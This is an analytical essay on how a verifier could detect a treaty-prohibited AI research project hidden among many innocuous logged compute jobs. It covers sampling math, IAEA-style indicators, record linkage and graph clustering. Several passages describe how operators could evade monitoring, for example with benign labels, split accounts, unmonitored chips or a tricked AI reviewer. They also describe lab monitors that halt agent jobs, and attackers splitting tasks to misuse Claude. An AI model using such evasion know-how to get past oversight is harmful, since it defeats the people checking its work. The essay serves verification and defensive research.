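# Inferring a Prohibited AI Project from Many Innocuous Logged Jobs

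## Why a single logged job does not show what the work is for

An international agreement could prohibit some kinds of artificial intelligence (AI) research and allow other AI work. A body called the verifier would then have to check that each laboratory, called an operator, complied. One source of evidence is the log, a computing system's record of the work it carries out. Each unit of work in the log is a job, which may be a training run, a model evaluation, a data-processing task, or a session in which an AI agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) writes and runs code. A prohibited project can consist entirely of jobs that look permitted, so the verifier has to decide whether a set of jobs, called a job group, amounted to one prohibited project.

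No agreement of this kind is in force, so statements about how well a verifier would do under one are inferences from proposals for AI verification and from fields with similar problems, such as intelligence work, nuclear safeguards and computer security.

### What a research ban would cover

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation, wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Their draft agreement would have the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They concede that the political will for it does not exist.

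The draft prohibits new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic), requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and does not restrict smaller ones. It also bans research that would advance AI toward superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. The ban is there because better algorithms make a fixed cap on size less effective over time. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that such improvements cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. After four years at that pace, a run at the 10²⁴ limit would match one that needed about 80 times as much computation at the start. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

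Inspectors can in principle check a limit on the size of training runs by measuring each run, but a research ban concerns what the work is for.

Research jobs would not stand out by their size either. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the algorithmic innovations used in two well-known models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of those innovations took less than the equivalent of eight H100s (a high-end AI chip from Nvidia) to develop, or roughly 10²¹ FLOP in total. That is a tenth of the level at which the draft agreement starts to require approval. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so a team that wanted a usable method would probably have to run some bigger tests too. But the draft also lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, so some research would never enter a log that the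 verifier sees.

### What a job record holds

A useful job record would include a unique identifier, the submitting account, the code version, the data read and written, the chips used, the start and end times, and the submitter's stated reason for the job. A machine can record most of these fields without anyone's cooperation. The stated reason is the only field that directly concerns purpose, but a person or an agent writes it.

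Parts of such a record already exist inside companies. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system that OpenAI announced in November 2026 as already running across its research infrastructure. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code requests a unique identifier from Control Room. Each time the job needs output from a model, it presents that identifier, and the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. OpenAI also requires every research job that involves agents to link to an approved safety case, a documented argument that the activity is acceptably safe. These measures are meant to stop misbehaving jobs, which OpenAI says takes at most 35 seconds from the decision. The identifiers would help a verifier count jobs and tell them apart, but would not show which jobs serve the same end. The safety case covers whether a job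 is dangerous to run, not whether a treaty allows the research.

The number of jobs makes the problem harder. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an article on Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August 2026 on the company's most-used internal platform. Anthropic's monitors analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. A separate system that reviews finished work flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a human. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that one to two transcripts per thousand were flagged. If both articles describe the same flags, the company's agents produce roughly 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. No staff of inspectors could read that many, so any method of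 identifying a project has to start from the records in bulk.

### Truthful records and what they amount to

Operators can make a log very hard to alter later without detection. The usual tool is a hash, a short string that a program computes from a file and that changes if the file does. The operator can sign the hash of each record with a secret key and give the signed hashes to the verifier as the jobs run. If the operator later rewrites a record, its hash will no longer match the one the verifier holds. Scher mentions one version, a signed ledger of an organisation's software code that inspectors could audit later.

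A signature shows only that the record came from the operator and that nobody has changed it since. If an employee enters "regression test" as the reason for a job that isn't one, the record will still pass every signature check.

Whether an operator logged all its work truthfully is a separate question from what that work was for. Current proposals focus mostly on the first question, the log's integrity, and the more technical ones state this openly.

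*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes placing taps on every wire between a data centre and the outside world. The taps hash all the traffic, and the verifier receives only the hashes, so the operator's secrets stay private. Later the verifier can pick any hash and demand the data behind it, which goes to a secure facility for checking. In the full process that the design assumes, the facility reruns the computation to see whether the declared inputs yield the recorded outputs, and a last stage evaluates the computation for legal compliance. Cankaya and colleagues leave both stages to others, and write that they do not engage with verifying "whether the declared workloads are compliant".

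Their treatment of sampling shows the difference between checking whether records are accurate and determining what the jobs are for. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With 0.1% of records false, 3,200 checks succeed 96% of the time, however long the log is. If only 60 records in a million were false, the same 3,200 checks would find one about 17% of the time, by the same formula. More checks would raise that chance, but no number of checks would help if all 60 records were accurate and the jobs were still steps in a prohibited project, because there would be nothing false to find.

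*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, sets out a broader plan that does cover compliance. The verifier should establish that declared uses of computing are as the operator claims, that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require, and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. Checking properties partly addresses what the work is for. It works well where a rule concerns one object, such as a requirement that a model score below some level on a test of dangerous skills, because the verifier can run the test on the model. But whether 60 jobs were steps toward a new training method is not a property of any single model, data set or program among them. The plan also covers only the use of thousands of chips over several months, and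 much algorithmic research happens far below that scale.

### Twenty-eight ways to check a research ban

Scher uses "restricted research" to mean whatever research an agreement prohibits. The paper lists 28 mechanisms that could help governments check compliance with such a ban, grouped by what each one targets.

| Target | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers, international search warrants, sting operations |
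| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | AI-assisted code review, resident auditors, advance registration of research plans, recordkeeping and disclosure on request |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for novel methods, review of training data, classification of what models read and write, broad chip-use monitoring |
| Spread of dangerous resources | 3 | Keeping models that can automate AI research, and the methods behind them, from spreading |

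Most of the list depends on people, premises or models, but four mechanisms rely mainly on records of computing work. Under recordkeeping and disclosure on request, an organisation keeps an auditable file of meeting notes, code changes and computing jobs and hands over what inspectors ask for. Scher rates this as easier to introduce than resident auditors but weaker as evidence. In AI-assisted code review, an AI system screens code, experiment logs and research documents and reports only findings that bear on compliance. It is hard to prove to outsiders that each review took place and to ensure that nobody has tricked or sabotaged the reviewing system. Review of training data means logging what a model learned from and checking it against the rules, which requires methods that are not yet ready for use.

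Broad monitoring of chip use comes closest to addressing the problem of scattered jobs. Classifiers would use power draw, memory traffic and the user's identity to estimate whether a workload belongs to a restricted project. Scher expects this to be simple only if the rule is simple, such as a ban on all new training, and thinks most realistic definitions of restricted research would be harder to enforce this way.

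Scher's example of a finding from code review is a piece of code that implements a novel training algorithm. This is an easy case because the prohibited work is in one file. Scher's catalogue does not explain how a verifier should reason when every file and every job passes review and only the combination is suspicious. Scher is cautious overall, judging that secret data centres are the hardest problem, that automated review is the best prospect for declared organisations, and that it remains uncertain how easily countries could verify a research ban at all.

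### Mosaic inference

Intelligence officers have long known that pieces of information that are harmless one by one can be combined to reveal a secret. Fredman (2025), who spent 36 years at the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, writes in *The 'Mosaic' Method and the Value of CIA Names to U.S. Adversaries* that CIA officers learn this "mosaic" concept from their first day. A foreign service might combine university enrolment data with flight records, conference attendance lists, publications and commercial credit information to work out who has access to sensitive material and who might be open to recruitment. Fredman was responding to a report that the CIA had sent the White House the first names and last initials of its recent hires by unclassified email. Former officials feared that an adversary could match even these fragments with driving-licence records and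 social media accounts.

A mosaic inference is a conclusion that many records support together but none supports alone. Fredman treats it as a reason for defenders to guard small details, whereas a verifier would be the one assembling them. The verifier's inference has to be more reliable, because a foreign service that misidentifies someone as an intelligence officer only loses some time, while a verifier that misreads a set of jobs accuses an innocent operator, and perhaps its government, of breaking a treaty. The risk of false accusations is one reason courts have had to ask how much mosaic arguments can prove.

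In 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which the attackers used its Claude model by dividing their operation into small tasks that each looked like routine technical work. Investigators recognized the purpose only when they considered the tasks together.

### A worked case

In this fictional case, with invented numbers, an operator may serve and maintain its existing AI models but may not develop new methods of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. This permission follows Scher's example of what today's AI companies could still do under a ban. The operator logs 1,000,000 jobs a month, and the verifier links related jobs into 10,000 groups, averaging 100 jobs each. The case assumes that one group in 10,000 is a restricted project.

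One of these groups contains 60 jobs from four accounts. Their labels are regression tests (reruns of old tests to check that a change has broken nothing), data cleaning, evaluation and hardware benchmarks, which measure how fast chips perform. Every label describes work that the operator is allowed to do. A team moving an existing model onto new chips would need tests and benchmarks, and might well clean data for the evaluations. But a team trying a new pre-training method would need much the same things. It would prepare a body of text, run short training experiments, which could pass as benchmarks, and compare the resulting models with older ones, which could pass as evaluation and regression testing. Reading the 60 records one at a time would not show which kind of team ran the jobs.

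The *base rate* is the share of job groups that are restricted projects, and so the probability that a given group is restricted before anyone looks at the evidence. In this case it is 1 in 10,000 (0.01%), or one restricted group in a typical month. A real verifier would not know this number, because it could count only the projects it had caught. Scher informally guesses that criminalizing frontier AI research would cut effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the guess speculative. Even if the guess is right, it does not give a base rate, since much of the remaining effort would presumably stay away from monitored chips.

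The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a piece of evidence points one way or the other. It is the probability of seeing that evidence if the group is a restricted project, divided by the probability of seeing it if the group is not:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | restricted) ÷ P(evidence | not restricted)

An honest maintenance team may label a job "regression test" because that is what it is, while a team hiding a restricted project may use the same label because it is common. If 30% of jobs carry the label in both kinds of group, the ratio of the two rates is 0.3 ÷ 0.3 = 1, and the verifier learns nothing from it. Most fields in a single record probably have ratios close to 1. An *indicator* is a feature of the records that is more common in restricted projects than in permitted work, so its ratio is above 1. If half of all restricted projects and one in twenty innocent groups showed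 some pattern, its ratio would be 0.5 ÷ 0.05 = 10. That alone does not make a group with the pattern ten times more likely to be restricted than innocent, because those odds have to be calculated from both the ratio and the base rate of restricted projects.

The *false-positive rate* is the share of innocent job groups that the method flags. The worked case has 9,999 innocent groups in a typical month, so if the verifier's method flagged 50 of them, its false-positive rate would be 0.5%. Because this rate covers only innocent groups, it does not determine the probability that a flagged group is restricted, which also depends on how many restricted projects there are and how many of them the method catches. People often overlook this and take a rate of 0.5% to mean that the probability is 99.5%.

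## Describing the prohibited project before searching for it

A verifier who opens a log without a clear idea of what to look for will probably find something suspicious. Among a million jobs a month, some groups will share odd hours, an unusual data set or similar names, and the verifier could easily imagine a prohibited purpose for one of them. Choosing the pattern after seeing the data also multiplies false alarms, for statistical reasons explained in a later section. So before searching, the verifier should write down what a prohibited project would have to do and what records each step would leave.

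### How nuclear inspectors describe a weapons programme

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep nuclear material out of weapons, has had such a description since the late 1990s. It grew out of Programme 93+2, a reform the agency began in 1993. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022), one aim of the reform was to verify that states' declarations are complete as well as correct. Inspectors can test correctness by comparing a declaration with what they find on site, but to test completeness they have to look for what a state hasn't declared, so they need to know what an undeclared programme would look like.

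The agency's reference for this is the Physical Model, an internal encyclopedia of the steps between uranium ore and material for a weapon. *Integrating IAEA's Physical Model with JRC's The Big Table document search tool* (Versino, El Gebaly and colleagues, 2013) describes its structure. Each step, such as enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, has its own volume. The volume covers all the processes that could accomplish the step, under up to ten headings that include specially designed equipment, dual-use equipment (which also has civilian uses), research and training, and by-products. It also lists indicators, which agency staff and consultants rate as strong, medium or weak.

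Published accounts differ on what the ratings mean. *Reorganizing the Physical Model to Enhance Its Value to the IAEA* (Reed and Feldman, 2021) rates an indicator by its specificity, or how particular it is to one step. *The potential of open source information in supporting Acquisition Pathway Analysis* (Renda, Kim and colleagues) defines a strong indicator as necessary and sufficient for an activity, a medium one as necessary but not sufficient, and a weak one as neither. That scheme has no grade for an indicator that is sufficient but not necessary, such as a file of code that implements a banned training algorithm. Few careful projects would leave such a file in plain view, but finding one would be conclusive.

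An indicator's likelihood ratio is the probability of finding it in a restricted project divided by the probability of finding it in innocent work. A specific indicator is rare in innocent work, so the denominator is small, and a necessary indicator appears in every restricted project, so the numerator is 1. The verifier should estimate both specificity and necessity, because finding a specific indicator is strong evidence against the operator, while not finding a necessary one in complete records is strong evidence in the operator's favour.

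Reed and Feldman want the IAEA to rate necessity separately. Manufacturers can make gas centrifuge rotors from either carbon fibre or a very strong steel, so neither material is necessary for enrichment by centrifuge. They also propose a rating for items that are important wherever an inspector finds them. Uranium hexafluoride is used at several steps, so its presence doesn't show which step is under way, but an inspector would always want to know about it. In the worked case, a long training run from scratch might deserve the same rating, because the operator has permission only to serve and maintain existing models.

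Their main criticism is that the Physical Model concentrates on plants already running at industrial scale and describes the research and construction phases less well. The phase affects how useful an indicator is. A machine that winds carbon fibre suggests that someone is making centrifuges, but nobody would use one in a working enrichment plant. Under a ban on AI research, the research phase is itself the violation, so a verifier would most want to copy the least developed part of the nuclear model.

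The Physical Model lists steps and their signs. A second tool, acquisition path analysis, identifies the sequences of steps a particular state could follow. Analysts collect what they know about the state's nuclear facilities and skills, map the possible paths, judge whether the state could carry out each step, and estimate how long each path would take. Renda and colleagues report that the IAEA counts a path as technically plausible if the state could use it to obtain roughly enough material for one bomb within five years. In the glossary's example, the state diverts declared spent fuel, secretly reprocesses it at a declared plant, and converts the plutonium to metal at an undeclared site. Inspectors already visit the sites used for the first two steps.

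An operator could violate a research ban by comparable paths. It could run every experiment on logged chips under permitted labels. It could run the small experiments on unmonitored chips and only the large ones on logged chips. Or it could obtain a finished method from elsewhere, in which case the log would show only the method's adoption. These paths would leave different records, so the verifier would need a description of each path.

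It is hard to decide whether to publish the descriptions, because an operator that knew them could use them to hide a prohibited project. Renda and colleagues list ways a state can hide a programme, including cover stories, alternative processes and mixing suspect purchases with legitimate ones, and such an operator could use all of these. The IAEA gives only its Department of Safeguards access to the Physical Model. But if the descriptions are secret, an accused operator cannot check that the verifier wrote them beforehand. The verifier could give the operator a hash of the description before opening the logs and reveal the text only if it made an accusation. The operator could then confirm that nobody had rewritten the description to fit its jobs.

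### The steps of a new pre-training method

A list of steps has to start from a particular rule, so the list below uses the worked case's ban on new pre-training methods. An ablation is an experiment that removes one component of a method to measure how much it contributes. A scaling curve is a formula fitted to the results of small runs to predict the result of a larger one. The baseline is the existing method that the new one has to beat. The specificity ratings are judgements for this one operator and are not based on data.

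| Step | What the log would hold | Permitted work with similar records | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Jobs that read a large body of text and write a filtered copy | Cleaning data for evaluations | Weak |
| Small trials | Many short training runs that differ in one setting | Hardware benchmarks that train a small standard model | Medium |
| Ablations | Repeats of a trial with one component switched off | Switching off parts of a program one at a time to find a fault | Weak |
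| Runs at rising sizes | The same code training larger and larger models | Measuring how speed changes as chips are added | Medium |
| Fitted scaling curves | A small job that reads results from runs of several sizes and writes a formula | Forecasting the cost of serving more users | Medium |
| Comparison with a baseline | The same tests on a new model and an old one | Regression tests | Weak |

Every step has a permitted counterpart, and none gets a strong rating, partly because research runs can be tiny. The post *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025) describes the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as efficiently as possible. In the timed version, contestants had cut training to 2 minutes 20 seconds on eight H100 chips. A record of such a run would look much like a hardware benchmark. Curve fitting can be just as inconspicuous. *A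 Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) is an openly published example. It gives a formula that predicts how a model's error falls during training under different learning-rate schedules, which are plans for raising or lowering how much the model changes at each training step.

The Transformer would have been easy to overlook. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, the study behind Scher's figure of eight H100s, estimates that all the experiments in the original Transformer paper, including ablations, took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is 1/250 of the level at which the draft agreement would require approval for a single run. The Transformer's developers trained every model on one machine with eight chips of a type sold in 2016.

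A prohibited project is more likely to differ from routine work in how its steps fit together. A team migrating an existing model to new chips wants the new results to match the old ones, and its jobs should stop once they do. Researchers developing a new method want better results, so their trials would probably hold the data and the model fixed while changing the method, then test the best variant at a larger size. A useful description would therefore list the steps with their order and time span, and would include what the records of a finished migration should look like.

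The description would also have to allow for projects that skip steps. Nine of the 36 innovations in Barnett's study used a negligible number of operations. Eight of those nine were faster ways to compute the same result, so the developers did not need to train a whole model to prove that the method worked, although they often needed many chips to test it. A project like this could skip ablations, rising model sizes and scaling curves, so a verifier who required all six steps would miss it. If the agreement also forbids such methods, they need their own description.

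### When many jobs count as one project

Sixty jobs could match all six steps and still be unrelated work by four teams. The verifier needs a rule for deciding which jobs belong to the same project, and that rule must work for AI agents as well as people.

Suppose an operator gives several hundred agents separate maintenance tasks and lets them read one another's notes. One agent, told to shorten the nightly hardware benchmark, finds that a different learning-rate schedule makes its small training run finish sooner. Another reads the note and tries the schedule on a larger model. A third, assigned to write reports, fits a curve to both results. Together, the agents have invented and partly tested a new pre-training method without anyone planning it.

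The most familiar rule would be a *common instruction*, under which jobs are one project if they all carry out the same order or plan. Michael Bratman sets a similar condition for joint action among people. They share an intention when each intends that they do the thing together, their plans for doing it fit, and all of this is common knowledge among them. The three agents would fail Bratman's condition, since none of them intended a joint project or knew that there was one. They would also fail the common-instruction test, because no instruction mentions a training method. If the verifier instead counts the operator's general wish for efficient systems as the instruction, then every job in the log carries out the same one. The test works better where one agent divides a task among others, because its session record would contain the orders it sends them. But an operator that wanted to hide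 a project could give the decisive instruction in a conversation that no computer records.

Under the *use of outputs* test, jobs belong together when one reads what another produced. A verifier can apply this test using records of data read and written, without judging anyone's intentions. It would connect the agent with the note to the agent that tried the schedule, and both to the one that fitted the curve. The arms of an ablation study do not use each other's results, so the test must also group jobs whose results a later job compares. Nearly all the work at an AI company reads the same few models and data sets, so following every connection would group a million jobs into one project. The test can also miss connections, because a person can look at a graph on a screen and start the next run with a different number, leaving no file to connect the two. The next section covers how to link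 jobs in practice despite these problems.

The *contribution* test starts from a result, such as a working new method, and counts every job that helped produce it, whether or not anyone meant it to. It would include the three agents and leave out the hundreds that only read the same notes.

A real case shows why such a test is needed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that one of the company's internal models devised a better learning-rate schedule during an evaluation. The evaluation used a version of the NanoGPT speedrun in which the aim is to train the small model in as few steps as possible. According to Prime Intellect, an AI company that ran agents on this version, the rules fix the model, the data and the architecture. Entrants may change only the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model during training) and related settings such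 as the learning rate, so they can do well only by finding a better way to train.

Under the rule in the worked case, "evaluation" would have been a truthful label for that job, because its purpose was to measure what OpenAI's model could do. But the job also produced a new pre-training method, and a verifier who sorted jobs by label or purpose would have classed it as permitted. It is less clear how much the method would matter for large models. A commenter on *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* compared such contests to a hobbyist finding better ways to grow a common bacterium, and thought they were quite unlikely to help frontier companies.

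Other entrants then adopted the schedule, and OpenAI lists six successive records that cite it, including one from Anthropic's model Opus 4.7, which Prime Intellect was evaluating. The entrants worked for different organisations, and the closest they had to a common instruction was the contest's published goal, yet each used what an earlier one had produced. A test for a common instruction can therefore give a different result from a test for the use of outputs. Prime Intellect found that agents were good at combining existing methods but struggled to come up with new ideas and needed human records to build on. If that holds more widely, unplanned research by agents should leave plenty of traces of one job using another's output.

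The contribution test works only if the verifier has first found a result, and most research produces no successful result. The test would therefore miss a failed attempt to develop a banned method, which may still break the agreement. It also covers people who did nothing wrong, such as the engineer who set up the nightly benchmark.

Work on group agency suggests a way to tell accidental contributions from organised ones without asking what any member intended. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organised group can be an agent in its own right, with goals that its procedures produce and that need not match those of its members. If that can be true of a committee or a company, it might be true of a fleet of AI agents. A verifier could look for persistence. If other agents keep taking up the same problem after trials fail, until something works, the fleet is pursuing a goal even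 if no agent has been told of one. A single lucky note that two other agents happened to read would not show this. Philosophers dispute whether such a group really has intentions, but the verifier would not need to settle that.

The tests suit different stages of the work. A verifier can apply the use-of-outputs test to records in bulk, so it is the natural way to group jobs. The contribution test is the better guide to whether a group amounts to restricted research, since a new method has the same effect on AI progress regardless of intent. The IAEA's glossary likewise specifies that acquisition path analysis involves no judgement about whether a state intends to follow a path. A common instruction would matter most when the verifier decides how to respond, because a deliberate violation calls for a different response from an accident. Scher evidently expects accidents, since one of his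 mechanisms, the advance registration of research plans, would mainly prevent restricted research from happening by mistake. He adds that it is inherently difficult to predict what a piece of research will lead to. Whether a common instruction is essential would depend on the wording of the agreement. It would be essential under a ban on "research intended to" produce new methods, but not under a ban on developing them.

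### How much of the project the logs would hold

Even a good description helps only if enough of the project took place on logged chips. Barnett's study is the best available evidence on this. He identified 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the models they grew out of. From each innovation's original paper, he added up the computation for all the models trained and noted the capacity of the hardware. He then counted how many innovations would have fitted under various limits. A limit of eight H100s would have allowed about half of them, as would a limit on total operations set at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

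The evidence on operations is firmer than the evidence on hardware. Barnett's table gives operations for all 36 innovations, 18 of which took less than 10²¹ FLOP. It gives hardware figures for only 23, of which 13 or 14 fit within eight H100s. The missing hardware figures are mostly for innovations that took the most operations, including ten of the 12 that took more than 10²² FLOP, and their developers probably used larger clusters. The true share that fit within eight H100s could therefore be somewhat below half.

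Barnett notes that published papers leave out most failed experiments, so his totals are a lower bound on the computation developers used. They are not a lower bound on what the work required, because researchers short of chips would run smaller experiments and stop them sooner. The totals also leave out later work that tested the innovations at larger scale, and the study does not cover methods that companies kept secret or methods for the stages after pre-training. The failed experiments would help a verifier, since a real project would leave more jobs in the logs than the published figures suggest. Rising computation use would help too. Among innovations that took a significant amount of computation, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If hardware use also keeps growing, Barnett projects that the median innovation of 2028 would involve about 1,000 H100s. But the figures come from laboratories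 that had plenty of chips, and a ban would push researchers to use less computation.

Two thirds of the innovations took less than 10²² FLOP across all their experiments, so none of their runs would have needed approval under the draft agreement. About 16 of the 23 innovations with a hardware figure would have fitted within the draft's exemption for 16 unmonitored H100s, so their developers could have done all the published experiments without creating a record for the verifier to read.

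This is why Scher considers unmonitored data centres the hardest problem. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of about eight H100s worldwide. A hidden site could run both the experiments and AI models that work through research ideas and write the code. At present a secret project needs skilled researchers, who are few enough for intelligence services to watch. Once AI systems can do most of the research, a secret project would need only the chips.

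Large training runs are harder to hide because they need many chips. Scher expects that violators with small hidden clusters would want to use large monitored ones for their bigger runs, and he proposes that inspectors review those runs for unfamiliar methods. If he is right, the log would tend to hold the later steps on the list (runs at rising sizes, fitted curves and comparisons with a baseline) but not the small trials and ablations. A large run that uses an unfamiliar method with no earlier trials would then be an indicator, though a weak one if the method could have come from a published paper or from work done before the ban. The description of this path should require only the later steps, because a verifier who also required the early ones would clear an operator who had done them elsewhere.

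## Linking jobs into groups that may be one project

The verifier can compare its description of a prohibited project only with a group of jobs, but logs are not divided into groups. The worked case assumed 10,000 groups. To form them, the verifier has to choose which fields can connect two jobs, draw a graph with jobs as points and connections as lines, weight the lines, and cut the graph where the lines are weak. Errors at this stage are hard to repair because nobody will examine a group that the method never formed.

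### Fields that connect two jobs

Seven fields could show that two jobs belong to the same project. A dataset fingerprint is a hash of the data a job read, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model.

| Field | Why jobs in one project would share it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Code version | Experiments on one method start from the same modified program | Everyone who runs the current standard release has the same version |
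| Dataset fingerprint | Fair comparisons need the same data | Popular test sets turn up everywhere, and a tiny edit changes the fingerprint |
| Parent job | One job started the other | A nightly script may start thousands of unrelated jobs |
| Checkpoint passed on | One job trained the model that the other tests | All maintenance work reads the same few released models |
| Account | One person or agent ran both | A team can use several accounts |
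| Budget | One project pays for both | A department may charge everything to one budget |
| Timing | One step soon follows another | Much of the company works the same hours |

An operator that wants to hide a project can easily open separate accounts, spread the expense over several budgets and run the jobs on different days. The flow of data between jobs is harder to disguise, because a job that tests a new model has to read the checkpoint that the training job wrote. The operator could alter the checkpoint slightly to change its hash, but the job that altered it would have to read the original.

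### Weighting the connections

Statisticians have faced this problem in *record linkage*, the matching of records about the same person. A hospital record and a death certificate may concern the same person without sharing an identity number, and names and addresses contain mistakes. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published the standard theory of record linkage in 1969.

The theory uses two probabilities for each field. *Assessing the accuracy of record linkages with Markov chain based Monte Carlo* (2019) defines m as the probability that the field agrees when two records represent the same entity, and u as the probability that it agrees when they represent different ones. For a verifier, the records are jobs and the entity is a project. The likelihood ratio for a link, as introduced earlier, is m ÷ u if the field agrees and (1 − m) ÷ (1 − u) if it disagrees. The base-2 logarithms of these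 ratios are weights that can be added, so +1 doubles the odds of a link and −1 halves them.

The values below are invented for the worked case.

| Field | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code version | 0.64 | 0.01 | +6.0 | −1.5 |
| Dataset fingerprint | 0.80 | 0.05 | +4.0 | −2.2 |
| Account | 0.40 | 0.05 | +3.0 | −0.7 |
| Standard library | 0.99 | 0.90 | +0.1 | −3.3 |
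| One job reads a file the other wrote | 0.10 | 0.0001 | +10.0 | −0.2 |

Two of the 60 jobs are labelled as a hardware benchmark and an evaluation. They use the same code version, data and library but different accounts, and the evaluation reads a file that the benchmark wrote. The weights add up to 6.0 + 4.0 − 0.7 + 0.1 + 10.0 = 19.4, so this pattern is about 700,000 times more probable for two jobs in one project than for two unrelated jobs.

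This evidence has to be combined with the starting odds of a link, which are low. If every group has 100 jobs, a given job shares its group with 99 of the 999,999 others, so the odds that a randomly chosen second job belongs with it are about 1 to 10,000. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio gives about 70 to 1 in favour of a link. Without the shared file, the total weight is only 9.3 and the probability of a link falls to about 6%, even though the code and the data still match.

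Fellegi and Sunter's decision rule has two thresholds. Pairs above the upper one are links, pairs below the lower one are non-links, and a clerk reviews those in between. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) describes this rule as optimal in that it sends the fewest pairs to the clerk for fixed rates of false links and false non-links. But a million jobs make about 500 billion pairs, so even if one pair in a billion fell between the thresholds, a clerk would have 500 pairs to read each month. The usual remedy, called blocking, compares only pairs that share a fairly rare value in some field and ignores the rest.

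Adding the weights assumes that the fields are independent, given whether the jobs match. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) notes that Fellegi and Sunter made this assumption in both of their methods for estimating m and u. Computing jobs would often violate it. If a launch script fixes both the code version and the data set, agreement on the data set adds no evidence beyond agreement on the code version. Removing the data set's weight from the example lowers the odds from 70:1 to about 4:1.

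The verifier also needs values for m and u. It can estimate u from random pairs of jobs, because nearly all of them are unrelated. To estimate m, it needs projects whose membership it knows, such as finished migrations that the operator has documented. A hidden project may behave differently. Its members might avoid sharing accounts, and the true m for that field could then be lower than u, which would make a shared account slight evidence against a link. It may be safest to give accounts no weight, which would change the total in the example by less than one.

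### Cutting the graph, and two ways to get it wrong

The simplest way to turn links into groups is to put two jobs together whenever a chain of links connects them, but even a tiny error rate can then merge most of the groups. Suppose there are a million jobs in 10,000 groups, and the rule wrongly links one unrelated pair in 50 million. That produces about 10,000 false links, and since each joins two groups, the average group has two. If the false links fell at random, random graph theory implies that they could chain about 80% of the groups, or 8,000, into one. The verifier therefore can't rely on chains alone, though the 80% figure is only an illustration because false links would not be random in practice.

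A better method looks for sets of jobs with many strong links among themselves and few to other jobs, and cuts the weak links between sets. It needs a setting for how densely linked a group must be. A strict setting splits loosely connected projects, a lenient one merges neighbouring projects, and no single setting suits projects of every size.

The 60 jobs in the worked case illustrate both errors. Suppose the verifier groups jobs by account, and each of the four accounts used only one label. One group then contains only data cleaning, which matches the first step of the description. Another contains only hardware benchmarks, which could be small trials or runs at rising sizes. The remaining two contain evaluations and regression tests, which could be comparisons with a baseline. Each group has an ordinary explanation and matches only one or two steps, rated weak or medium in the description.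 The order of the steps, which was the best sign of a project, is lost because no group contains more than part of it.

Now suppose the verifier links all jobs that import the same data-loading library, and 6,000 jobs do. The project's 60 jobs are all in that group, but they make up 1% of it. The group will match all six steps of the description, as would almost any 6,000 jobs at an AI company, because every step has a permitted counterpart. If the verifier flags the group, it will also flag 5,940 jobs that had nothing to do with the project.

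Record linkage handles a library that nearly every job uses well, because a field that agrees in 90% of unrelated pairs gets a weight close to zero, as the table shows. The data-loading library is harder to handle because only 6,000 of the million jobs import it. Two unrelated jobs would both import it only about 36 times in a million, so a match looks like strong evidence of a shared project when it may mean only that two people chose the same tool. An operator could exploit this by importing an unusual library into thousands of innocent jobs.

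### How intrusion detection links ordinary events

Detecting intruders in a computer network is a similar task. An intruder may open files, start programs and connect to other machines, as employees do every day. To find such an attack, some detection systems build a *provenance graph* from a computer's audit logs. Its points are programs, files and network connections, and its lines are the events through which information passed between them.

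These graphs quickly connect nearly everything, a problem called dependency explosion. *NODOZE* (Hassan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a web browser that has been open for hours. An employee uses it to download a malicious file, and a technician later uses it to download a diagnostic tool. The log shows which websites the browser contacted and which files it saved, but not which site supplied which file, so the graph has to treat each saved file as depending on everything the browser had read before. If a program alternates between reading an input and writing an output n times, there are n real dependencies, but the graph contains n(n + 1) ÷ 2. For 1,000 inputs, that is 500,500. Any program that then reads one of the outputs inherits all of that output's dependencies. *HADES* (2024) describes the same effect between machines when a graph links them merely because they exchanged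 data.

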